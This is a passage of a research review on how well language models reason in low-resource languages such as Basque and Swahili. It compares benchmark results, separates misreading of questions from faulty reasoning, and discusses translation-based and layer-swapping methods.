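Before the extra training, Llama 2 scored at about chance on the proficiency exams. The trained model, Latxa, beat GPT-4 Turbo on those exams and on trivia about language and literature, but was far behind on the rest. Because each model wins on some tests, no single scale of "being good at Basque" could rank them correctly on all of them.

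Etxaniz and colleagues conclude that how well a model knows a language does not determine what it can do in it. They suggest that most of the maths questions take only basic Basque to understand, and their results for Yi-34B, an English-centred model from 01.AI, support this. Yi-34B got 27.3% on the proficiency exams, hardly better than guessing, but answered about five more of the roughly 249 maths and computing questions correctly than Latxa did.

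The proficiency exams, however, cover reading comprehension, vocabulary, spelling and writing as well as grammar, all by multiple choice. They come from the qualifying test for an advanced certificate in Basque, and Latxa's mark of 60.7% is not impressive. Its lead of 4 points might be partly due to how the researchers collected the answers. They gave Latxa credit when it assigned the highest probability to the right option, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had to write its choice in reply to instructions in English. The 38-point gap in maths and computing is much too big to be explained by this difference in method.

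### People judge the Basque and the content separately

The lead on the proficiency exams didn't last. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) built new versions of Latxa from Llama 3.1 and compared them with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Proficiency exams | Reading long passages | School maths in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
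| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 49.7% | 45.6% |
| Latxa 8B | 52.8% | 59.7% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6% | 72.2% | 76.4% |
| Latxa 70B | 68.0% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 84.4% | 79.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.6% | 87.4% | 85.2% |

Both commercial models now beat Latxa on the exams, but the table's comparison of the small Latxa with the large Llama is cleaner than the one with GPT-4 Turbo, because these two models come from the same family and the researchers scored them in the same way. The small Latxa scores 9 points higher than the large Llama on the proficiency exams but 22 points lower at maths, where it gets nearly half the problems wrong.

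Multiple-choice exams don't show how well a model writes, so Sainz and colleagues invited Basque speakers to put their own questions to pairs of models and say which answer had the better content and which had the better Basque. About 1,680 people gave 12,890 preferences over two weeks. The researchers converted these into chess-style ratings, in which a model gains by being preferred to a strong opponent.

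| Model | Rating for Basque | Rating for content |
|---|---|---|
| Latxa 70B | 1083 | 1127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1082 | 1150 |
| GPT-4o | 1093 | 1183 |

The ratings for Basque are equal within the margin of error of 10 to 13 points either way. GPT-4o leads Latxa in content by 56 points, well outside that margin. If the ratings use the usual chess scale, people would prefer GPT-4o's content to Latxa's about 58% of the time.

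This is probably the best evidence from Basque that equally fluent models can differ in the content of their answers, because people judged the writing itself. The difference is modest, though, and Latxa isn't a clear case of a fluent model that reasons badly, since it does as well as GPT-4o at school maths. "Content" is also a broad category. Claude beat GPT-4o on all nine benchmarks that Sainz and colleagues list for both models, yet people rated GPT-4o's content higher. As with the Chatbot Arena votes, some raters may not have checked whether an answer was right.

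Schools have had a similar problem with pupils learning a second language. In 1979 the Canadian education researcher Jim Cummins distinguished the conversational language children pick up from their friends from the academic language they need for lessons and exams. He estimated that immigrant pupils took about two years to become fluent in everyday English but five to seven to catch up with their classmates in academic English. In between, teachers and psychologists heard fluent English, assumed that language was no longer an obstacle, and took low test scores as a sign of low ability. Critics such as Carole Edelsky replied that "academic language" mostly meant being good at school tests, and Jeff MacSwan objected that the theory made some children look deficient in their own first language. The parallel with language models is loose, because Cummins was separating two kinds of language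 skill rather than language from thought, and a pupil who fails a history exam in English may know plenty of history in Punjabi.

### Does better Basque bring better reasoning?

The two abilities are still related. Among the models in Sainz and colleagues' study, most of them variants of Llama 3.1 8B, those with higher average scores on Basque benchmarks also tended to get higher ratings for how well they wrote Basque, with a rank correlation above 0.8. This is partly because only some variants had extra training on Basque text, and those without it did badly on both measures.

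The extra training in Basque helped much more with language than with maths, especially in the large model. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on the proficiency exams by 24.4 points, its maths score by 3.6 and its score on MMLU's general exam questions by 0.4. In the small model, the maths score rose by 8.4 points and the MMLU score by 6.7. The small model probably gained more on these two tests because it had more trouble understanding the questions, which the training could fix.

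*Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2026) fits the same explanation. Models were given 356 five-sentence stories, 239 of which describe something that couldn't happen. In one, George puts a glass in the microwave and only then fills it with water. The model has to judge whether the story is plausible, then find the sentences that conflict, then name the physical property involved, such as temperature or location. It gets credit for each step only if the earlier ones were right.

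In Basque, the 70-billion-parameter Latxa was slightly worse than Llama 3.1 at spotting implausible stories (81.5% against 84.8%). But it did better on the most demanding measure, getting all three steps right for 30.5% of the stories against 26.8%. Bengoetxea and colleagues take this as a sign that training on a language helps most with complex reasoning in it.

The evidence for that is weak. Those percentages correspond to 73 stories against 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Latxa also beat Llama by nine stories on the same measure in Italian, 96 to 87, and training on Basque is unlikely to have improved its Italian. Its lead was larger in the Western dialect of Basque, 67 to 42, but the researchers had used Latxa to convert the stories into the dialect, which may have favoured it.

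The small models provide better evidence. At 8 billion parameters, Latxa found the clashing sentences in 56 of the implausible Basque stories, and Llama found them in 27. Latxa was ahead on all three measures in Basque but behind on all three in Italian, as one would expect if the training had improved only its Basque. So fluency and reasoning in a language can improve together when a model starts out knowing little of it. Once the model can follow the questions, improving its Basque makes much less difference to its reasoning.

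Azurmendi, Arregi and Lopez de Lacalle (2025), in *Automatic Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation in Basque Language Learning*, found that Latxa also scored Basque essays more consistently than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they had trained only Latxa for this task, so the result is weak evidence about which model thinks better in Basque.

Training in a language can also make a model worse at other things. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes an attempt to teach models to write their reasoning in Cantonese, with little Cantonese reasoning to train on. The training made the models better at producing Cantonese reasoning, but it damaged their other abilities and made their answers less accurate. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the right language and script then brought the larger model's average score back to within 1.2 points of where it had been.

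Small changes in scores like these call for caution. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which trained models to reason in Greek, repeated one training run with only the random seed changed (the arbitrary number that determines, among other things, the order of the examples). It concluded that accuracy on a translated benchmark is "close to uninformative" about this kind of training, because of random variation between runs, the format of the answers, and test questions that had leaked into the training data. The school maths problems in Sainz and colleagues' study are also a translated benchmark, so the large Latxa's gain of 3.6 points on them might be noise. Three versions of the small Latxa, which differed only in the language of their practice instructions, gained anywhere from 0.8 to 8.4 points.

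## Whether a wrong answer comes from misunderstanding the question or from bad reasoning

The small version of Latxa probably got better at maths because the extra Basque training helped it understand the questions. If so, many of its earlier mistakes came from misunderstanding the questions rather than from bad maths. A model can get a Basque or Swahili question wrong because it misunderstood the question, because it understood the question but reasoned badly, or because it found the right answer but stated it wrongly. All three errors lower a benchmark score by the same amount.

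In one Korean question, a candle gets 2 centimetres shorter every hour it burns, and the task is to work out how much shorter it gets between 1 pm and 5 pm. The answer is 8 centimetres. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model, misread the candle as a matchstick and "every hour" as "every minute". It converted four hours into 240 minutes and multiplied by 2 to get 480 centimetres. It then wrote that this was a very large number and that it might have misunderstood the question. The arithmetic was correct, and the error came from misreading the question.

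### How to separate the stages

The candle example comes from Kang and colleagues, who treat understanding, reasoning and answering as three stages. They ran a language-identification program on traces from five models and found that the traces were overwhelmingly in English. For these models, then, understanding a Swahili question mostly means putting its meaning into English.

The researchers then repaired two of the stages and measured how much accuracy rose. To repair understanding, they began the trace themselves with "Okay, let's see. I understand the question as", followed by the benchmark's own English version of the question, and had the model continue from there. To repair the answering stage, they ignored the reply and took the final answer from the trace, so a correct answer that the model reached in English and then garbled in Swahili would still count. They had no comparable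 way to repair reasoning, so they attributed to it whatever the two repairs left unexplained.

Write S₀ for the model's unaided accuracy in a language, S_U for its accuracy with the English translation, S_T for its accuracy when the answer comes from the trace, and S_UT for its accuracy with both repairs. The multilingual reasoning gap H is the distance between the model's best language and this one, both unaided:

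H = S_best − S₀.

One repair may help more once the other is in place. Taking the answer from the trace achieves little, for instance, if the trace is about the wrong question. Kang and colleagues therefore measured the benefit of each repair twice, once alone and once on top of the other, and averaged the two. This is a Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors:

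understanding = ½ [(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)]

answering = ½ [(S_T − S₀) + (S_UT − S_U)]

reasoning = H − understanding − answering.

If either of the first two is negative, it counts as zero. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the easiest level of PolyMath in two languages. Its best language was English, at 96.5%.

| Condition | Swahili | German |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided (S₀) | 29.3% | 88.0% |
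| With the English translation (S_U) | 88.0% | 89.6% |
| Answer taken from the trace (S_T) | 31.7% | 87.5% |
| Both (S_UT) | 90.1% | 89.6% |

The Swahili gap is 96.5 − 29.3 = 67.2 points, which divides as follows:

understanding = ½ [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = ½ [58.7 + 58.4] = 58.55

answering = ½ [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = ½ [2.4 + 2.1] = 2.25

reasoning = 67.2 − 58.55 − 2.25 = 6.4.

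Misunderstanding therefore accounts for 87% of the gap. The order of the repairs hardly matters here, but it matters a lot for Qwen3-1.7B. In Swahili, taking that model's answer from the trace adds only 1.1 points on its own, but 11.8 points once the model has the English question. The model evidently reaches quite a few right answers that do not appear in its reply.

### What the reasoning share contains

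The German gap is only 8.5 points. The same formulas attribute 1.85 points to understanding, none to answering, and the remaining 6.65, or 78% of the gap, to reasoning. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Qwen3-4B's main problem with German questions is bad reasoning.

Kang and colleagues include a language in their totals only if its unaided accuracy is significantly below that of the best language, by a Welch's t-test at the 0.05 level. German probably qualifies, because its gap of 8.5 points is about 2.5 standard errors if each of the 125 problems is an independent trial. But German barely affects the totals, because they weight each language by the size of its gap. Swahili accounts for 44% of the combined gap of the nine languages other than English, and German for 6%.

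The formulas give these results for four of the languages, in percentage points:

| Language | Gap | Understanding | Answering | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 67.2 | 58.55 | 2.25 | 6.4 |
| Telugu | 26.6 | 18.1 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 11.35 | 0 | 1.95 |
| German | 8.5 | 1.85 | 0 | 6.65 |

The reasoning share is about as large in German as in Swahili, although the web has vastly more German. The model reasons in English either way, so it is unclear why a German question would make it reason worse. The share may not actually measure reasoning. If neither of the other shares is negative, the formulas reduce it to S_best − S_UT (96.5 − 90.1 = 6.4 for Swahili), which is how far the model still falls short of its English score after both repairs, whatever the cause.

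The added opening may itself cause some of the errors attributed to bad reasoning. On English questions, which need no translation, accuracy was 96.5% without the opening and 95.2% with it. That difference is fewer than two problems out of 125 and may be due to chance. If the drop is real, it accounts for 1.3 of the percentage points attributed to reasoning.

Faulty questions could also explain wrong answers. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) extended PolyMath to 18 more languages and found translation errors in the existing versions and some wrong answers in the English data. The German questions look suspicious because Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, when given the English text, both scored lower in German than in any of the other nine languages, including Swahili and Telugu. On the science and engineering questions from MMLU-ProX, Qwen3-4B did slightly better in German (77.8%)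 than in English (77.0%). So I would not infer from the PolyMath result that the model reasons badly about German questions.

### Is it really misunderstanding?

The translation turns a Swahili problem into an English one, so it isn't surprising that the model does nearly as well as it does in English. The model reasoned in English with and without the translation, so a score of 88.0% doesn't show that it can reason in Swahili. When *MGSM-Pro* (2026) had models reason in the question's own language, their average accuracy fell. The translation experiment shows only that a model can reason well in English about a Swahili question if it interprets the question correctly.

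The harder levels of PolyMath offer evidence of misunderstanding that doesn't depend on the added translation. This is how Qwen3-4B did unaided:

| Level | English | Swahili | Ordinary words as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (school problems) | 96.5% | 29.3% | 88% |
| Medium (university-level exams, easier competitions) | 74.7% | 45.6% | 46% |
| High (harder competitions) | 53.9% | 28.8% | 61% |

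In Swahili, the model did about as well on competition problems as on school problems, and much better on exam problems. Bad reasoning can't easily explain this, because competition and exam problems are harder and need more reasoning. The likely explanation is that school problems consist mostly of words, whereas much of an exam problem is formulas (last column), which look the same in Swahili and English.

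Larger models misunderstand the question less often. On the school problems, unaided accuracy in Swahili rises from 7.2% to 29.3%, 61.3% and 73.3% as the Qwen3 models grow from 1.7 to 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. With the English translation, the three larger models all score between 88% and 94%. The far stronger models that Sapenov and Savelka tested had such small gaps between languages that there would be little gap to divide between misunderstanding and bad reasoning.

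Kang and Kim, who supplied the kitten problem, checked for misunderstanding more directly. They had GPT-5.5 read four models' wrong answers to the school problems in ten languages and judge whether each showed a critical misunderstanding of the question. GPT-5.5 found such misunderstandings in 358 of Qwen3-4B's 433 wrong answers (83%), but in only 59 of the much larger gpt-oss-120b's 142 (42%). It saw only the final replies, so it may have mistaken some bad reasoning for misreading. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports a similar contrast between languages. When QwQ-32B reasoned in English, translation mistakes caused 77% of its wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones.

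A model can also misunderstand a question and still answer it correctly. In *TAPO*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Swahili maths problems by rewarding correct answers, which raised its accuracy from 13% to 39%. They found that it often reached the right answer through a misreading. One problem was about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre. The model took it to be about 2 cages for birds and half as much space for pet birds, and correctly answered 3. The three-stage method would count such questions as understood, so it may underestimate how often models misread.

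### Translation skill predicts the scores

These results challenge the claim that inferring good reasoning from good language is a fallacy. Reading comprehension is part of formal competence, so most of Qwen3-4B's Swahili gap is a failure of language. The model also scores well where its language is good.

Kang and colleagues had five models translate sentences from ten languages into English, and GPT-4.1 graded the translations from 0 to 100. They compared the grades with each model's accuracy on the school problems, expressed as a fraction of its accuracy in its best language. For Qwen3-4B in Swahili, that fraction is 29.3 / 96.5 = 0.30. The correlation between the grades and these fractions was 0.951, which seems to justify inferring how well a model will do on problems in a language from its skill with that language.

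Translating from Swahili into English tests how well a model reads Swahili, while a fluent Swahili reply shows a user only how well it writes. But writing quality also seems to predict benchmark scores. In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on translation from English into many languages. For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, the best measure of translation quality had a median correlation of 0.91 with scores on other benchmarks. The correlation was weaker for school maths (0.72) and for INCLUDE, a test of knowledge in its local context (0.62).

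Even so, translation quality depends on accuracy as well as fluency. A fluent Swahili sentence with the wrong meaning is a bad translation, and the better measures are designed to penalise it. The amount of training text could also produce much of the correlation by improving everything at once. *M-GATE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between average translation quality in 29 languages and their shares of Common Crawl. More German training text, for example, includes both more well-written German and more German exam questions. Issaka and colleagues accept that their results don't establish a cause.

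Language skills also do not all improve together. In *M-GATE*, Grok 4.20 and two Mistral models translated better with reasoning switched on, but became worse at judging whether a sentence contained a grammatical error.

A more basic reply is that translation skill predicts scores, and scores depend on more than reasoning. Someone playing chess over a bad phone line may lose because they mishear moves. The correlation between line quality and their results could be close to 1 even if their chess never changed. Qwen3-4B is in a similar position when it gets a question in Swahili. If reading Swahili and solving the problem were a single ability, an English translation could not have raised its accuracy by 58.7 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against language-thought conflation, particularly the idea that a model that is bad at a language must be bad at thinking.

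A correlation of 0.951 would still be very useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, but it describes averages over whole languages, and a few extreme cases strengthen it. Relative accuracy is above 0.8 for most of the 50 combinations of model and language, but only 0.08 for Qwen3-1.7B in Swahili. Huang and colleagues looked at individual problems, using only those that Qwen2.5-3B nearly always solved in English. The correlation between how well the model translated a problem and how often it solved that problem was 0.583. Squaring the two correlations shows that translation quality accounts for 90% of the variation between languages and 34% of the variation between problems.

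Hämmerl and colleagues found a weaker link when they tested 27 reasoning models in their 18 new languages, which range from Hindi to Lower Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 7,000 speakers. Better performance in maths was only weakly associated with translation ability and mainly associated with a general ability to follow instructions. Machine-translating the problems back into a high-resource language didn't help much, which seems to contradict the Swahili result.

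There are two reasons not to give this too much weight. The translation program may have damaged some problems, a risk Kang and colleagues avoided by supplying the original English. Hämmerl and colleagues also limited replies to about 2,000 tokens, and Qwen3-4B used nearly 2,600 on average for the school problems alone, so some of the failures may be unfinished solutions. Still, their results suggest that misunderstanding isn't the main obstacle for every model and test.

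### Translating only when it helps

If misreading is the main problem, then translating only the questions that a model misreads should recover most of the lost accuracy. Kang and colleagues tried this with a method they named Selective Translation:

1. The model works on the original question.
2. A small classifier examines the model's internal state at the end of the trace and predicts whether it misunderstood. The researchers trained it on questions that the model had got wrong unaided but right with a translation.
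3. If the classifier predicts a misunderstanding, GPT-4.1 translates the question into English, and the model starts again with the translation at the beginning of its trace.

The method raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on the school problems from 81.1% to 88.0% while translating 19.3% of them. Translating all of them raised it to 89.4%. In Swahili, the method translated 86% of the questions and raised accuracy from 29.3% to 81.3%. The benefit was much smaller for gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy rose from 88.0% to 88.9%, because it had misunderstood fewer questions.

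Asking the model whether it had understood the question worked badly. The researchers scored each detection method by averaging its accuracy on understood and misunderstood questions, so a coin toss would score 50%. The classifier scored 85.5%, random guesses based only on how often the model fails in each language scored 66.2%, and Qwen3-4B's own answer scored 61.6%. A user who asks a small model "Did you understand my question?" may therefore learn less from the reply than from knowing which language the question was in.

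Kang and Kim went further and trained the model to call a translator in the middle of its reasoning. For each training question, they sampled four attempts with an English translation and four without. They counted translation as useful if it raised the share of correct attempts by at least 50 percentage points. After showing the model examples of both approaches, they trained it by reinforcement learning with these rewards:

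| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, with a useful translation | 1.1 |
| Right answer, without translation | 1.0 |
| Right answer, with an unnecessary translation | 0.9 |
| Wrong answer | 0 |

Across four tests in ten languages, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 54.4%, and it called the translator for 20.3% of the questions. Translating every question for the untrained model gave 55.4%. On the school problems in Swahili, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 89.6%. (The starting point differs a little from 29.3% because the two studies used different settings.)

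For comparison, Kang and Kim trained the model on the same questions with a reward for correct answers and no translator. Its accuracy in Swahili fell slightly, to 29.6%. One would expect this if the model could already do the maths and was misreading the questions.

Training can also make a model read better. Huang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B translate each question itself before solving it, and rewarded the translation and the solution separately. Its Swahili accuracy reached 49.0%, compared with 40.9% when they rewarded only the solution. But when Kang and Kim adapted this method to Qwen3-4B, the model reached only 39.2% in Swahili, far below its accuracy with an outside translator.

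The trained model also called the translator for questions in Yoruba and Zulu, two languages it had not been trained on for this task. Its accuracy on the school problems rose from 8.5% to 56.3% in Yoruba and from 8.0% to 87.2% in Zulu. These figures may be inflated, because GPT-4.1 both produced the Yoruba and Zulu questions and translated them back. On science questions with human-reviewed translations, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 65.2% in Zulu but only from 42.3% to 46.7% in Yoruba.

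The model had learned to choose which questions to translate, as well as which languages. In Yoruba, it called the translator for 61% of the questions that it had solved only with a translation, and for 23% of those that it had solved without one. It still failed to call the translator for more than a third of the Yoruba questions for which it most needed help.

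## Reasoning in the user's language compared with reasoning in English

When Qwen3-4B called a translator for a Yoruba question, it still did its reasoning in English. Whether it could have reasoned in Yoruba is a different question. People who ask if a model "thinks in Yoruba" might mean any of these:

- It writes its reasoning trace in Yoruba.
- It computes with internal representations tied to Yoruba.
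- It solves problems posed in Yoruba.

Qwen3-4B solved some Swahili problems with reasoning traces in English, so a model can solve problems in a language without writing its trace in that language. A model could also write pages of Swahili and get every problem wrong.

### Changing one language at a time

Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, compared three set-ups: question and trace both in English, question in another language L with the trace in English, and both in L. Write A(question, trace) for a model's accuracy. The gap between all-English and all-L then splits into two parts:

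cost of a question in L = A(English, English) − A(L, English)

cost of a trace in L = A(L, English) − A(L, L).

The researchers got a trace in French by starting it with the French for "Okay, I will try to find a solution" and letting the model continue. Their hardest test was 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, with five attempts at each problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, scored 56.3% when everything was in English. The table shows its scores on translated questions.

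| Language of the question | English trace | Trace in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 58.7% | 41.7% |
| Chinese | 58.0% | 39.7% |
| Swahili | 55.3% | 25.3% |
| Japanese | 55.0% | 6.0% |
| Afrikaans | 52.3% | 30.3% |
| Thai | 51.0% | 21.3% |
| Marathi | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| Latvian | 47.7% | 21.3% |
| Telugu | 45.3% | 17.3% |

On average, translating the question lowered the model's score by 3.7 points, and a translated trace lowered it by another 28.4. In Swahili the drops were 1 point and 30 points. These results are hard to compare with the earlier finding that Qwen3-4B mostly misread Swahili questions, which seems to show the opposite. Qwen3-4B is a much smaller model, and the questions it misread were wordy school problems. It also always reasoned in English, so that experiment could not measure the effect of a Swahili trace.

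The French row looks like a case of a model writing a language well but reasoning worse in it, although nobody graded the quality of its French. The model must have known the maths and understood the questions, since it solved 58.7% of them when it reasoned in English.

Some of the lowest scores have less to do with reasoning. Barua and colleagues marked an answer wrong if less than 90% of it was in the requested language, and only 25.3% of the Japanese attempts met that standard. About 24% of those were correct (6.0 / 25.3), which is similar to the results for Thai and Latvian. Length is another problem. A related model with 32 billion parameters wrote about 12,100 tokens per AIME problem in English and 31,100 in Telugu. The limit was 32,768, so most of its Telugu attempts must have come close to it, either because Telugu text takes more tokens or because the model was repeating itself.

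Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the 70-billion-parameter model's mistakes by type. Faulty output, such as endless repetition, rose from 0.7% of the mistakes in English traces to 11.3% in non-English traces. Faulty logic fell from 47.6% to 34.4%, but the model made far more mistakes overall in the non-English traces, so its logic didn't necessarily improve.

How much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in L also depends on the task. On MMLU-ProX, the 32-billion-parameter model did better with Chinese and French traces than with English ones. Its English traces there were about a quarter as long as on AIME, and Barua and colleagues think that length explains the difference. A small disadvantage at each step would add up over a long trace. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time in English and 98% in French, its chances of getting through 10 steps without a mistake are 90% and 82%, but for 50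 steps they are 61% and 36%. (Real models sometimes catch their own mistakes, so this is only a rough picture.) However, MMLU-ProX also tests knowledge of subjects such as psychology and law, so trace length isn't the only difference between the two benchmarks.

*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* found a similar pattern on school maths and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions, which the researchers used in Danish and five Indian languages. They ran each model four times per condition. The models usually answered better when they reasoned in English, and the advantage was larger on the science questions. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to count useful behaviours in QwQ-32B's reasoning traces, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. These were more common in English, although GPT-4o-mini may be worse at spotting them in Telugu.

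Reasoning in English can also cause errors, because the model has to translate the question first. According to the study, translation caused between 33% and 44% of the wrong answers on the science questions, depending on how much training text the languages had. Reasoning in English was still more accurate overall, so reasoning in the question's language must have caused more errors than it prevented by avoiding translation.

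### Matched training makes the gap much smaller

These comparisons favour English, because most of the models had been trained to write long traces in English and had little or no training in writing them in the other language. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, gave models the same amount of training on traces in each language. They used Gemma 3 to translate about 500,000 English examples of maths, code, science and conversation into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. For each of these languages, they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on about 10 billion tokens each. Both copies were trained on questions and answers in that language, but one had traces in the same language and the other had traces in English. They also trained one copy entirely in English.

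The table gives average scores on five tests: school maths, AIME, GPQA Diamond, general knowledge and programming. The last column comes from an extra test in which the copies that reason in L got the questions in English but still reasoned in L. Barua and colleagues' three set-ups did not include this combination.

| L | Question and trace in L | Question in L, English trace | English question, trace in L |
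|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| German | 72.6% | 75.7% | 73.9% |
| Spanish | 72.4% | 74.3% | 73.7% |
| Chinese | 70.8% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 70.5% | 72.4% |

Reasoning in the user's language instead of English now lowers scores by only 1.9 to 3.5 points. The drop is larger on AIME, at 5 to 7 points in most languages and 12 in Swahili, but even that is a big improvement on Barua and colleagues' result. They trained the same base model on 20,000 English traces, and it scored 24.7% on the Swahili AIME problems when it reasoned in English and 0.3% when it reasoned in Swahili. On school maths in Swahili, Lasbordes and colleagues' copy that reasons in Swahili beat the one that reasons in English, 93.2% to 89.7%.

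The last column helps separate reading from reasoning. In Swahili, switching the question to English raises the score by 5.4 points, and switching the reasoning trace raises it by 3.5. Lasbordes and colleagues conclude that understanding the question remains a main bottleneck. The Swahili results fit that conclusion, as do the Chinese results by a smaller margin. In French, German and Spanish, the language of the trace matters more than the language of the question. Faulty translations of the test questions may also account for some of what looks like misreading.

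The remaining gap may also be partly an artefact of translation. Only the English traces were originals, so the other copies were trained on machine translations, which lost some coherence because they were made in pieces of about 2,000 tokens. Better translations would probably narrow the gap further.

A much smaller model gives a similar result for many more languages. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with 3.35 billion parameters, one trained to reason in 45 languages and the other trained the same way but with all its reasoning traces in English. The multilingual model wrote its trace in the user's language more than 93% of the time on each of six tests. Outside English, it scored within 3 points of the English-reasoning model on five of them, including writing tasks and questions about local culture. On the sixth, the harder levels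 of PolyMath, it scored 11.1 and the English-reasoning model scored 18.6. So with proper training, reasoning in the user's language has little effect on scores for most tasks but still lowers them substantially in difficult mathematics.

### Borrowing layers from the English model

Lasbordes and colleagues also investigated where in the model the six languages differ. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, numbered from 0 to 35. For each layer and each language, they subtracted the parameters before training from the parameters after it, which gives a long list of changes, Δ. They then compared the changes for each pair of languages:

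similarity = (Δ_A · Δ_B) / (|Δ_A| |Δ_B|).

A value of 1 means that training on the two languages changed the layer in the same direction, and 0 means that the two changes were unrelated. The average was low in the first and last layers but about 0.6 in layers 13 to 22. This suggests that the middle layers learned much the same thing whatever the language, while the outer layers handled reading and writing the language.

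All six sets of examples came from the same English originals, so some similarity is unsurprising. But that would not explain why it is concentrated in the middle. A better test of a shared core is to move it from one model to another:

1. Take the copy trained to reason in French.
2. Replace its layers 13 to 22 with the same layers from the copy trained in English.
3. Leave everything else alone, and test it in French without further training.

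The hybrid still wrote its traces in French nearly 100% of the time, and its average rose from 72.4% to 74.7%. The copy that reasons in English about French questions scored 75.0%, so the swap closed 89% of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.36) / (75.04 − 72.36) = 0.89.

If the borrowed block extended past layer 22, the traces reverted to English. In Chinese, about 60% of the traces reverted even with the original block, so the researchers had to end the block at layer 20.

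The averages make the swap look more complete than it is. Here is the share of the gap that it closed on all five tests together and on AIME alone, worked out from the study's scores:

| Language | Five tests | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| French | 89% | 48% |
| German | 83% | 50% |
| Spanish | more than 100% | 46% |
| Chinese | 27% | 25% |
| Swahili | 60% | 22% |

On the hardest maths, at least half of the gap remains in every language. The French average is so good partly because the hybrid beat the English-reasoning copy on school maths and programming, offsetting its lower scores elsewhere.

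Middle layers from the German or Chinese copy didn't improve the French copy. This is compatible with a shared core, since there is no reason to expect a German-trained core to be better than a French-trained one. It does mean the English core is better than the others. Lasbordes and colleagues suspect that the base model's middle layers were already aligned with English before they trained it. A simpler possible explanation is that the English copy learned from original traces and the others from translations. Distinguishing between these explanations would require traces first written in French and then translated into English.

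The French hybrid is also a reason to be careful with the phrase "thinks in French". It writes its trace in French and solves French problems, but this training used no French examples for ten of its layers.

### Is the ability missing or just not reached?

A model that reasons badly in Korean might lack the ability to reason well, or it might have the ability but not use it when working in Korean. If a small change that teaches the model no mathematics greatly improves its results, it probably had the ability already.

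Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained further on over a trillion tokens of mostly mathematical text in English and Chinese. Barua and colleagues gave both models the same reasoning training in English, then tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. When the questions were in Chinese and the reasoning traces in English, the maths training raised accuracy slightly, from 89.6% to 91.4%. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 39.8% when the traces were also in Chinese, though the maths model could plainly still solve most of the problems, since it did so with English traces. Part of the drop may come from traces that strayed out of Chinese, which were counted as wrong.

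The ability to reason in a language can also return after little training. Barua and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on 1,000 worked solutions, either in English or translated into the language of the test. When the models reasoned in the question's language, their average accuracy on MATH-500 was 33.4% after training on the English solutions and 78.3% after training on the translated ones. Both sets contained the same mathematics, so the difference must come from learning to express it in another language. With a different base model, Olmo 3, the advantage of the translated solutions was only 16.5 points, so how much ability this training recovers depends on the model.

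Mofakhami and colleagues replaced a tenth of their training mixture with ordinary questions and answers in many languages, with no reasoning shown. In languages with no reasoning traces in the training data, the model's accuracy on school maths rose from 49% to 67%, and the share of its traces written in the user's language rose from 46% to 89%. This isn't clear evidence of hidden reasoning ability, because although ordinary questions and answers teach few reasoning steps, they might well improve the model's reading.

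Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, tried to reach the ability directly, without any training of the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" out of thousands. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as quantity or rate. To improve a model's Korean, they did the following:

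1. Find problems that the model solves in English but not in Korean.
2. List the features that stand out in the English solutions but never in the Korean ones, and drop the most common, which probably have little to do with reasoning.
3. For each remaining feature f, calculate w_f, its average strength in correct English solutions minus its average strength in correct Korean ones.
4. While the model writes a Korean solution, add α Σ w_f d_f to its internal state at layer 20, where d_f is the direction of feature f and α sets the strength of the push.

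With Gemma-2-9B, the method raised accuracy on Korean MATH-500 problems from 49.2% to 52.4%. English accuracy was 56.9%, so it recovered 42% of the gap. On average across languages, it recovered 25% to 33% of the gap on the two maths tests, whether the features came from English or Spanish. The output mostly stayed in the original language.

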